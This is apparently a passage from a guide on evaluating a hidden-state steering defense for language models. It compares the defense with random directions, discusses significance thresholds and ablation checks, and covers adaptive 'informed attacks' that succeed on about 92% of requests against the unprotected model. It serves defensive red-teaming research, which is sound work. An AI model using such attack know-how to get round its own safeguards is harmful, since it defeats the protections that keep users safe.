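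The repair still does much better than a random change, which leaves 95% of requests vulnerable. This is evidence that moving states toward the chosen region matters. The random change also accounts for nine of the 12 points lost on harmless requests, so most of the damage probably comes simply from disturbing the hidden states. Similarly, Russinovich found that some random directions reduced performance on harmless tasks more than CounterSteer's chosen direction did.

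This comparison needs at least 19 random directions to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If a defender ranks the chosen direction against $k$ random ones, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, which occurs when the chosen direction beats them all.

The defender should also set the repair's strength to zero and repeat the informed attack. The attack's success rate should return to about 92%. If it stays much lower, the attack code probably has a bug.

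Suppose the trigger stayed off in 70 of the informed attack's 92 successes. A better denoiser could then prevent at most 22 of them, so the defender should work on the trigger first or try running the repair all the time. Either change creates a new defense, which needs a new informed attack with new test requests.

A repair that passes its designer's tests may still fail against attacks the designer didn't think of. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers publish their code and give outsiders an easy way to send prompts to the defended model.
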